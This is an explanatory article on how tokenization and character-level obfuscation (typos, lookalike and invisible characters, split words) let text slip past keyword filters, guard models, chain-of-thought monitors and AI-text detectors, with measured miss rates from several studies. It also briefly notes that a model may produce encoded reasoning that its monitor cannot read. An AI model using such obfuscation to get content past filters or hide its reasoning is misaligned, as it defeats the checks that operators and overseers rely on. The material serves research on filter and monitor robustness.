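# Character-level obfuscation and the robustness of content filters and monitors

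## How text becomes tokens, and what filters and monitors read

Character-level obfuscation means changing the characters of a text so that an automatic checker misses its meaning but the intended reader still understands it. Spammers have used it against email filters for decades. It now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers run checkers alongside them. A content filter blocks or flags text on its way into or out of a model. A monitor checks a model's reasoning, outputs or actions for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. Either can fail on text that the model interprets correctly.

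Much of the trouble comes from how each program takes in text. The word "umbrella", for example, can also be typed as "umbrela", "u m b r e l l a", or "umbrellа", where the last letter is Cyrillic. A person recognises all four and, on most screens, cannot tell the Cyrillic version from the normal one. A keyword list containing "umbrella" matches only the normal spelling and misses the other three unless someone has added rules for them. A language model receives a different series of numbers for each version but will usually still work out that the text is about an umbrella.

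### Characters, code points and bytes

Computers store letters as numbers. The Unicode standard assigns a number, called a code point, to each character of nearly every writing system. Version 18.0 contains 172,808 characters (Unicode Consortium, 2026). The Latin "a" has code point 97 and the Cyrillic "а" has 1072, so a program that compares code points treats them as different letters, just as it does "a" and "q". Characters like these, which look the same but have different code points, are called lookalike characters, or homoglyphs.

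Files and networks carry bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so another rule is needed to represent each code point as bytes, and on the web that rule is usually UTF-8. According to W3C's *Character encodings*, UTF-8 uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, two for the letters of several other alphabets, and three or four for everything else. The normal "umbrella" therefore takes eight bytes, and the one with the Cyrillic ending takes nine.

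One visible character can also consist of several code points. W3C gives the example of the Vietnamese letter ề, which can be stored as a plain "e" followed by a circumflex and then a grave accent. Unicode also has a single code point for the letter, so two people can type the same Vietnamese word and produce different code points without intending to deceive anyone. Programs handle this by normalizing text, which means rewriting it into a standard form before comparing or checking it. Some code points are invisible. One of them joins separate emoji of a man, a woman and a boy into a single picture of a family, so a filter that deleted every invisible character would split the picture back into three emoji.

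### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models process text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word, rather than directly as code points or bytes. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives only those numbers.

Most current models have a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). The method dates from 1994, when it was used to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Those systems had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words, with no entry for a rare name or a long German compound. Of 100 rare words that Sennrich and colleagues examined in their German data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, which a competent translator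 can often translate from their parts. So they used the statistics of the training text to choose which parts should get an entry.

*Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main platform for sharing AI models, demonstrates the procedure on a corpus of five distinct words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The vocabulary starts with only the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u, and each word is split into letters. The procedure then counts how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs.

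1. The pair u+g occurs 20 times (in "hug", "pug" and "hugs"), more often than any other. The tokenizer adds "ug" to the vocabulary and joins the two letters wherever they meet.
2. This changes the other counts. The pair p+u had stood at 17, but "pug" is now p+ug, which leaves only the 12 cases in "pun". The most frequent pair is u+n with 16, and "un" joins the vocabulary.
3. Now h+ug leads with 15, and the tokenizer gains its first whole word, "hug".

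The toy example stops after three merges, but the next would be p+un. Merging continues until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. That size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 merges in one of their systems.

To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "bug", which never occurred in the corpus, becomes b+ug. The same three merges turn "hug" into one token, but they split altered spellings of it. "Huug" becomes h+u+ug, because the extra letter separates "h" from "ug". "H u g" becomes three single letters, because merges do not cross spaces. If a lookalike character replaces the "u", no merge applies, and this small tokenizer records an unknown character because it has no entry for the lookalike. Tokenizers such as the one for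 OpenAI's GPT-2 avoid unknown characters by starting from the 256 possible bytes instead of from letters, so they can always spell out an unfamiliar character. Even then, none of the altered versions contains the token "hug".

Two other methods matter because many text classifiers descend from models that use them. WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's BERT, takes the longest vocabulary piece that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest. If no piece fits, it replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). In Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, which uses the same five words, all of "mug" becomes an unknown token because the vocabulary has no "m", whereas byte-pair encoding would have lost only that letter. Unigram, which Kudo (2018) introduced in *Subword Regularization*, starts from a large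 vocabulary and removes the least useful pieces. It then splits each word in the most probable way, where a split's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.

### One string, many tokenizations

A word of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps between its letters, and each gap is either cut or not. That makes 2^(*n*−1) ways to divide the word, counting the undivided word as one, so the eight-letter word "umbrella" has 128. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives a smaller example, with a vocabulary of "a", "aa" and "aaa". The string "aaa" has 2² = 4 divisions: aaa, a+aa, aa+a and a+a+a.

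Real vocabularies lack most of the pieces these cuts would need. In the toy vocabulary above, "hug" could be divided in four ways, but hu+g is impossible because "hu" is not a token. That leaves the whole word, h+ug and h+u+g. The tokenizer always produces the whole word, which is the canonical tokenization. The other two are non-canonical, though they spell the same text.

The number of possible tokenizations grows rapidly with the length of the text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted more than 10^267 tokenizations of their abstract under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. A model usually assigns nearly all its probability to the canonical tokenization, but not always. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma does not split "tongueless" into "tongue" and "less", yet the model gave that split a probability of 0.518, against 0.474 for the canonical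 one.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) formally defines the ideal of invariance to tokenization. Let 𝒯(*x*) be the set of all token sequences that decode to the text *x*, and let *f* be the model. The model is invariant to tokenization if *f*(*t*₁) ≈ *f*(*t*₂) for any two sequences *t*₁ and *t*₂ in 𝒯(*x*). The usual training does not enforce this, because models see almost only canonical sequences, though many chat models come fairly close to it in English. How finely canonical tokenization splits text also depends on the language. Under the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the canonical tokenization of Tamil, Bengali and several other languages is already close to one token per character.

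A misspelling changes the characters in a text, whereas a non-canonical tokenization keeps the characters and cuts them into unusual tokens. When somebody types "umbrela" into a chat window, the tokenizer cuts the misspelled text in its canonical way. Feeding a model the correct spelling in unusual pieces requires giving it token numbers directly, which is easy for anyone who runs an open model on their own computer. Researchers like to do this because the text stays identical, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from the cuts alone. The two cases are similar for the model, which receives fragments where it would normally receive a familiar token. But a filter that receives plain text is exposed only to the misspelling, because its own tokenizer cuts the correctly spelled word afresh.

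Models also produce non-canonical sequences themselves. Geh and colleagues found that this happens more often the longer a model writes, mostly in computer code and in languages other than English. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) offers a plausible reason: with all three kinds of tokenizer, a sequence that becomes non-canonical stays that way, whatever tokens follow. A checker that reads the output as plain text will not detect this.

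### What the checkers read

Keyword and pattern lists match characters. A keyword list matches exact strings, while a pattern, usually a regular expression, matches a whole family of strings, such as "umbrella" with any number of spaces between the letters. These lists are fast, take little compute, and can be inspected by anyone. But someone has to foresee each variation, and the lists only work on topics that can be recognized by particular words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for cleaning training data, including a word-list blocklist, with three more elaborate safety models. Even without misspellings, the filters missed the content that the safety models flagged most, which concerned intellectual property, privacy and politics.

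Small text classifiers take tokens as input and return a label or a score. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers of a neural network), while a chat model has billions. According to Meta's *prompt guard* documentation, both sizes detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is meant to refuse, and prompt injection, which is instructions planted in a web page, email or file for a model to read while it works for someone else. Such a classifier is small enough to run on every message. It also has its own tokenizer and vocabulary, so the tokens it receives may differ from those the chat model receives. Meta evidently regarded tokenization as a weak point, since its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* model card mentions a modified tokenizer that resists "fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace".

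A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to filter content. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes its generative version, which takes a prompt or a reply and writes a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial, along with a category of harm and, for replies, whether the assistant refused. Most open guard models classify a reply only once it is complete. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes a streaming version that labels each token as the assistant produces it, so an operator can stop a reply before it ends.

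Guard models disagree with one another even on unaltered text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Qwen3Guard and another guard model, MD-Judge, had an agreement score of 0.604, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Meta's Llama Guard, whose categories derive from the company's usage policy, differed from both. A guard model that passes an altered text might also have passed the original, so any measurement of obfuscation needs the result on the original as a baseline.

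Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The monitor is usually a second language model that receives the task, the reasoning and often a record of the actions taken, and rates how suspicious they look together. Reading the reasoning is useful because a harmful plan may appear there before the model acts on it. This only works if the reasoning is in words that the monitor can follow.

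An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text, rather than the text itself. *GAVEL* (2026) describes the aim of such monitoring as detecting a restricted concept inside the model regardless of the exact wording. If the model has interpreted a misspelled word correctly, those numbers should encode the word's meaning, but only someone with access to the model's internals can look for it.

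### Who alters text, and how

Obfuscated text reaches a checker from three sources. A user may write it to get a forbidden request past a filter, though far more users misspell words because they type fast or are writing in a second language. A third party may place it in material that the model reads for a user, who is then the likely victim. The model may also write reasoning for its own later use in a form that the monitor cannot read. This encoded reasoning can arise because somebody asked for it or because training favoured it.

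Misspelling and splitting, as in "umbrela" and "u m b r e l l a", break up a word's tokens but leave it legible to a person. Lookalike and invisible characters change the code points but leave the text on the screen looking the same, or nearly the same. In its September announcement, the Unicode Consortium cited research showing that sequences of invisible variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of a symbol, can be used to attack AI applications. Whole-text encoding, such as Morse code, replaces every character according to a rule. A person who doesn't know the rule can't read the encoded text, and a keyword list won't match it. The model has to decode the text before it can use the content at all.

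Some combinations of source and alteration are more likely than others. A user alone with a chatbot can openly encode an entire request, since no human is looking and only the filter could block it. Someone who writes a malicious web page has more reason to use invisible characters, because human visitors would notice a paragraph of gibberish.

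## Why language models can still read misspelled and broken text

Language models can usually recover a word from fragments, even though almost all of their training text was split into tokens in the standard way. They perform far better when researchers split unchanged text into unusual tokens than when the characters are altered, which is the only change an ordinary chatbot user can make.

### Unusual cuts in unchanged text

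Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, Meta's Llama-3.1 and the Allen Institute's OLMo-2. They used 20 benchmarks, including science questions, trivia and mathematics. Each model received the prompts in canonical tokens, in a random tokenization finer than the canonical one, and with one token per character.

On average, Qwen kept 93.4% of its canonical performance with random tokenization and 90.8% when the text was split into single characters. Llama kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 73.1% and 62.0%. The losses varied widely between benchmarks. With single characters, Qwen's score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell only 3.6 points from 94.4, while OLMo's fell 49 points from 85.4. But Qwen's score fell 26.6 points from 72.4 on the Winograd benchmark, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

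Language models generally perform worse when text is split into smaller tokens. To produce tokenizations finer than the canonical one but coarser than single characters, Zheng and colleagues ran byte-pair encoding but skipped each merge with a fixed probability, from 0.1 to 0.9. Skipping more merges split the same text into more tokens, and performance declined as the number of tokens rose (*p* = 0.003).

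The three models also did somewhat better when they wrote a short answer than when they picked an option directly. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing helps because models write in canonical tokens, so they soon have some normal text to build on. But Ghosh and Jyothi found roughly the opposite with random tokenization in 27 languages, which makes this explanation doubtful.

Unusual tokenizations improved results on some tasks. With single-character tokens, Llama's score rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000,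 accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Although the model is trained on the canonical tokenization, that tokenization can obscure letters and place values that a task depends on.

### Why chat models cope better than base models

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat model by instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with good answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models prompts in single-character tokens, at most 32% of the output words were on a list of 10,000 common English words. One base model, asked for a recipe, replied with words such as "haviin" and "hoome", though it was clearly responding to a request about having guests at home. After instruction tuning, the models mostly wrote normal English.

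Zheng and colleagues conclude that base and chat models both recover the meaning of a prompt split into unusual tokens but treat it as badly misspelled. A base model continues in the same style and its output becomes garbled, whereas a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the request looks. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. When asked to repeat a word split into unusual tokens, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat model 92.0%, so the base model recognised the word almost as well. The models were also asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which one was misspelled and the other was spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the models could not tell the two apart but does not prove that they took both for misspellings, although the base model's garbled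 output suggests that they did.

Zheng and colleagues tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, in several ways to find out which part of instruction tuning is responsible. After ordinary tuning, its spelling score was 0.786, meaning that about 79% of the words it wrote were on the list of common words. Tuning still worked when they also trained the model to predict the requests, and when they replaced the chat template (the fixed markers around each turn) with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels. But the score dropped to 0.070 when they removed all markers, so that each answer ran straight on from its request. It was also low, at 0.181, when they kept the markers but cut single answers in two and labelled the halves as request and answer. The model needed examples in which the request and answer were separate pieces of writing with a marker between them. This supports the idea that a base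 model fails because it continues in the style of the prompt.

Some of the ability develops during pretraining. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo-2-7B programming problems in canonical and unusual tokens at different stages of its training and compared the model's internal activations. The differences shrank during pretraining in every layer they plotted except the last, where they grew. The share of problems the model solved from unusual tokens rose slowly during pretraining, then jumped at instruction tuning. Its score with canonical tokens jumped at the same stage, so part of the improvement may come from the model getting better at programming.

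### How early layers put words back together

Models often have to rebuild words from fragments, because tokenizers split even correctly spelled rare words and names. The splits can also obscure how words are related. Zheng and colleagues mention that GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". A model that has learned how its tokens are spelled can connect the two words more easily.

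A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2-7B). In each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Attention updates this list with information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's list separately.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are single tokens in Llama 2-7B and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry the hidden state of the last piece most resembled. Around layer 15, it was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they instead put a typo in each word, by swapping two adjacent letters, deleting one or adding one, the figure was only about 40%.

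Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the steps of this reassembly in the same model by comparing splits that work with splits that fail. For example, po+or produces a hidden state close to that of "poor", but err+or does not produce one close to that of "error", even though the last piece is the same. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word. Across 6,409 pairs, copying the attention output in the second layer closed 53% of the gap, so attention brings in information about the earlier piece.

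In other pairs the first piece was the same, as in fo+lder, which works, and fo+od, which doesn't. In these pairs, copying attention closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward network closed 53%. The feed-forward network evidently combines the signal from the earlier piece with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same split between attention and the feed-forward network in twelve models, always within the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

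A language model's ability to reassemble a split word depends on where the word is split. When "advanced" is split as "ad+vanced", Llama 2 predicts nearly the same next words as it does after the unsplit word, such as "technology". When it is split as "advance+d", Llama 2 predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models use the words they rebuild in this way. They gave models prompts split into single-character tokens and could recover between 51% and 97% of the original tokens from the hidden states, depending on the model and benchmark. When they subtracted the part of each hidden state that corresponded to the rebuilt word, accuracy fell sharply if they began in the early layers and hardly at all if they began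 in the late ones. Preventing the letters of a word from attending to one another did similar damage. The models evidently rely on the rebuilt words and do not work directly from the letters.

Within a model family, larger models read broken text better. With single-character tokens, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points on ARC-Easy in its 1.5-billion-parameter version, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Differences between families are harder to explain. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% of the tokens on that benchmark and Qwen2.5-7B only 54%, yet Llama lost 35.8 points. One possible reason is that Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, where they matter most. But Yang and colleagues found no single design feature that accounts for the differences.

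### When the characters themselves change

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, altered grade-school mathematics problems by adding typos, shuffling all the letters within words, or inserting one to three invisible characters after every visible one. Each word given typos had one letter deleted, one replaced, two swapped and one added, which is much more damage than ordinary typing causes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by five of the models they tested.

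| Model | Unaltered | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | All words shuffled | 1 invisible per visible character | 3 invisible per visible character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
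| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Fragmented tokens explain only a small part of these losses. When Zhuo and colleagues left the text unaltered but split it into single-character tokens, Llama-3.1-70B still solved 88.3% of the problems, a loss of about 5 points. Inserting one invisible character per visible character lowered its score by 84 points. Qwen3-30B solved 91.4% with single-character tokens and 93.5% when they split each word at a random point. Retention figures above 90%, like those of Zheng and colleagues for Qwen, are therefore weak evidence of how well a model will read deliberately garbled text.

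The models read shuffled words better than misspelled ones, even though shuffled words look worse to a person. Shuffling keeps every letter, whereas deleting or replacing letters destroys information. Zhuo and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the models' position encoding helps by giving nearby letters similar positions, which makes their exact order less important. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that models rely mainly on the form of a scrambled word, while people shift between form and context depending on how badly it is scrambled. That would help explain why models do so poorly when the letters are wrong.

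*Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reported that GPT-4 could handle text almost flawlessly even when all the letters in each word were scrambled, though no other model tested could. Each of the four kinds of typo used by Zhuo and colleagues lowered accuracy by no more than 40% when applied alone. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that milder errors than theirs, closer to those of hurried typing, also disrupt reasoning. It changed a single letter or swapped two in 5% to 30% of words.

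### Explicit and implicit repair

Zhuo and colleagues looked for two ways a model can repair text: explicitly, by writing out a clean version in its chain of thought, and implicitly, inside its layers. When the text had one invisible character for each visible one, 67.3% of Qwen3-30B's replies included a rewritten problem, but only a third of those rewrites were accurate. The model solved 93% of the problems it had rewritten accurately, 28% of those it had rewritten with errors, and 33% of those it had not rewritten.

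Rewriting the damaged text seems to help the model solve the problem, though an accurate rewrite could also be a sign that the model had already understood it. Telling the model to clean up the text first raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it a worked example raised it to 78.8%. The benefit disappears when the text is too badly damaged. With 30% of words shuffled, Qwen3-30B solved 76.0% of the problems when it had to rewrite them and 68.8% when it was not allowed to. With every word shuffled, the two figures were 34.5% and 35.0%.

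Explicit repair also depends on implicit repair. When the model rewrites "the" from letters with invisible characters between them, it produces the whole word as one token instead of copying it letter by letter, so it must have recovered the word before writing it. Zhuo and colleagues found attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, that mostly pick out the visible characters. This filtering gets worse in longer texts. When the researchers put irrelevant background before each problem and inserted one invisible character per visible one throughout, accuracy fell from 43.4% with no background to 5.2% with the longest background. A program that deleted the invisible characters would work equally well at any length.

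A chain-of-thought monitor can read the clean text if the model writes it out. Qwen3-30B never wrote it out in about a third of its replies to text with invisible characters, so a monitor would have had to interpret the altered prompt itself. Content filters that check the prompt before the model answers always have to do this, and many are small classifiers that lack the chat model's ability to repair text. Decoding a cipher is a different skill, because the model has to apply a rule to the whole text.

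### Differences between languages

Most of these experiments used English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested unusual token splits across 27 languages and six benchmarks. On average, random tokenization lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B by 23.8%, Qwen3-8B by 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B by 9.9%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered them by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. English was among the most stable languages. As the splits became finer, Qwen's and Gemma's scores fell much more in Basque and Dutch than in English.

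Performance tended to drop more in languages that the tokenizer already splits into many tokens per word. Longer token sequences are not the main cause, because most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only unusual splits within 5% of the canonical length. When the task was to match sentences with their translations, single-character tokens reduced performance relatively little in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and most in Thai. These experiments did not change the characters, so they do not show how well a model reads misspelled Basque or Thai.

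Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to make Qwen3-8B more robust by training it on English science questions, each tokenized in up to 30 ways. Across all the languages, its average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly tokenized questions and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonically tokenized ones. The relative loss from random tokenization stayed at about 8.6%, so the training improved the model's answers in every language but barely reduced its sensitivity to tokenization.

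## Why classifiers miss text that people and models understand

Chat models can usually repair broken words, but a text classifier learns a narrower task. It learns from examples which tokens go with a label such as "spam" or "harmful". A token that was rare in those examples has little effect on the classifier's output, even if it is a fragment of a word that would have determined the label if left intact.

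### What a classifier learns about tokens

The simplest such classifier is logistic regression, which gives each token a weight. It adds the weights of all the tokens in a message to a fixed starting value, the bias, and converts the total *z* into a probability that the message is spam with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Training raises the weights of tokens that occur mostly in spam and lowers those of tokens that occur mostly in ordinary mail. A token that never occurred in the training data usually keeps a weight of zero.

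A hypothetical spam filter has a bias of −2, a weight of +3 for "refund" and zero for every other word in the message. The total is 1, so the probability of spam is 0.73. If a misspelling splits "refund" into two fragments with weights of 0.1 and 0, the total falls to −1.9 and the probability to 0.13. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, the filter stops the first message and passes the second, though any reader would recognise the word in both. A WordPiece tokenizer might instead replace the misspelled word with its "unknown" token. That token stands for every unfamiliar word, so its weight is not specific to "refund".

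Most current classifiers are neural networks that use word order and context. Many start from a pretrained language model, so they can reassemble some broken words, but altered characters still greatly reduce their accuracy. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested how well nine models that convert a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning could rate the similarity of two sentences. The models kept 87% to 89% of their normal performance when 10% of the words were deleted, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced at random.

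Comparing character changes with word deletions at the same rate is somewhat unfair, because replacing a tenth of all characters damages about 40% of five-letter words. But a single changed character also disturbed more tokens (2.7 to 3.7) than a single deleted word (1.0 to 1.7), because the tokenizer has to split the damaged word again. The number of disturbed tokens is only part of the explanation. When both alterations disturbed the same number of tokens, deleting words changed a model's representation about three times as much as changing characters, presumably because fragments keep some of a word's meaning.

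### From disguised spam to guard models

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 16% and 19% of search queries contain typos. Spammers trying to evade a filter use far more. Misspelling also worked against a newer kind of filter, Perspective, which came from Google and its sister company Jigsaw. Perspective scored how toxic a comment was, meaning how likely it was to make people leave a discussion, using models trained on millions of comments rated by panels of ten people. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) showed that small changes in spelling lowered the scores of example phrases from Perspective's own website.

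Google responded by moving away from ordinary tokens. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement model that reads bytes, and reports that the model beat strong alternatives on tests that included obfuscated text that people can still read. Google (2023) later announced that Gmail's spam filter had switched to an encoder that reads characters.

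Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that researchers are losing their de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Guard models now do much of the filtering around chatbots, and most of them use the tokenizer of the language model they are based on. In that respect they are closer to the 2017 version of Perspective than to the version that replaced it.

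### Guard models and misspelled requests

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models, plus the chat model Mistral-7B with two moderation prompts. They used 100 plainly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones. They used software to pick out the keywords in each request, then either put one typo in every keyword or disguised every keyword in one of six ways, such as leaving out the vowels.

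The table shows the percentage of requests that ten of the guard models got wrong. In the columns headed "any", a request counts as missed if at least one of its altered versions got past the guard.

| Guard model | Unsafe, missed: unaltered | Mixed typos | Any typo | Any disguise | Safe, blocked: unaltered | Mixed typos | Letters replaced by similar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 99 |
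| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 92 |
| Llama Guard | 14 | 26 | 48 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0 | 10 | 24 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 49 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 6 | 17 | 39 | 51 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 28 | 50 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 23 | 44 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 43 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 20 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26 | 33 | 56 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
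| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 40 | 48 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of all guard-model downloads in early 2025, missed one unsafe request when the requests were in their original spelling and eight when they contained mixed typos. Someone who could try every kind of typo would have got 20 requests past it.

Obfuscation rarely gets unsafe requests past IBM's Granite Guardian models, but the models also block many safe requests that contain altered text. The 2B version blocked half of the safe requests when they contained typos, and all but one when similar-looking symbols replaced letters. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that these models have learned to treat disguised keywords as unsafe whatever the request is about. As a result, they also block safe requests from people who type carelessly or are still learning English.

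These samples are small and all in English. The requests are also very blatant, so the miss rates on subtler ones could well be higher. A chatbot may still refuse a request that the classifier misses, so a miss does not necessarily lead to a harmful answer.

### Symbols that split words

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, inserted symbols into jailbreak prompts so that the tokenizer would break up the words. On average over six collections of jailbreaks, Llama Guard let through 90.5% of the altered prompts, compared with 70.1% without the symbols. The increase was largest where Llama Guard had been doing well. The share it let through rose from 38% to 87% in one collection and from 47% to 95% in another. The chat model behind it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, still refused most of the altered prompts, and only 6.7% of them led to a harmful answer.

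SelfGrader, the guard that Zhang and colleagues propose, let through 2.5% of the jailbreaks without symbols and 2.2% with them. Llama Guard outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", whereas SelfGrader has a chat model grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100. The score is the average of all possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than the single grade the model would write. If the model put half its probability on 80 and half on 90, the score would be 85. A second score measures how benign the prompt is. The final score is the average of the malicious score and 100 minus the benign score, and the guard blocks any prompt that scores above 50.

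Zhang and colleagues credit the numerical scale, because averaging over many grades is more stable than relying on one decisive word. But their experiments suggest that other parts of the design matter more. When they removed the graded examples from the prompt, the pass rate without symbols rose from 2.5% to 70.3%, about the same as Llama Guard's. When they kept the examples but allowed only two grades, it rose to just 11.1%. The symbols also had almost no effect on SelfDefend, a rival guard that relies on written verdicts, which passed 43.7% of the prompts without them and 43.1% with them. The robustness may come mostly from using a chat model that can repair broken words and giving it examples of what to block.

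SelfGrader blocked 1.9% of ordinary harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless prompts with symbols in them, so SelfGrader could share Granite Guardian's weakness. In a collection of multilingual jailbreaks, SelfGrader passed 11.8% of the original prompts and none of those with symbols, which hints that the symbols themselves may have triggered the blocking. But adding symbols to jailbreaks written by hand raised the pass rate from 1.3% to 9.1%.

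### Lookalike letters and a detector of AI-written text

Some classifiers judge how a text is written rather than what it is about, and altered characters defeat them too. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) studied a detector of AI-written text based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that many classifiers build on. When they replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, with lookalikes from other alphabets, the detector missed 13% of the machine-written samples. Replacing 20% reduced detection from 100% to 59%, and replacing 30% made no further difference. Mapping the lookalikes back to Latin letters restored detection to 98%, so the altered characters alone had caused nearly all of the loss.

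The same detector still caught 95% of samples after another model had rewritten them three times to sound more human. In a separate test, Creanga and Dinu searched for single words whose replacement would lower the score, and in 49 of 50 samples they found none worth replacing. The evidence is apparently spread over the whole text, unlike in the toy filter, where one word decides the result. Lookalikes work because they can damage tokens throughout the text at once. RoBERTa's tokenizer can encode any character as bytes, so it splits the damaged words into rare fragments instead of marking them as unknown tokens.

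The detector's perfect score on unaltered text is less impressive because it also flagged 76.3% of academic abstracts written by people. A stricter threshold removed these false alarms but reduced detection of machine-written texts to 1.2%. The detector seems to react to formal writing in general, which may be why many samples remained flagged no matter how many letters the researchers replaced.

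### How far the tokenizer is to blame

Existing models differ in size and training as well as in tokenizer, so comparing them cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect on robustness. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters that were identical except for the tokenizer. The models answered easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, both in normal form and with changes such as typos, missing accents and lookalike characters. Averaged across these changes, the most robust model lost 17% of its accuracy and the least robust lost 27%, with most of the others between 22% and 26%.

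Model size made little difference. With the same tokenizer and training, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%, respectively. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design is the dominant influence on this kind of robustness. But all their models lost a good deal, and none was trained to be robust, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far training could compensate for a poor tokenizer.

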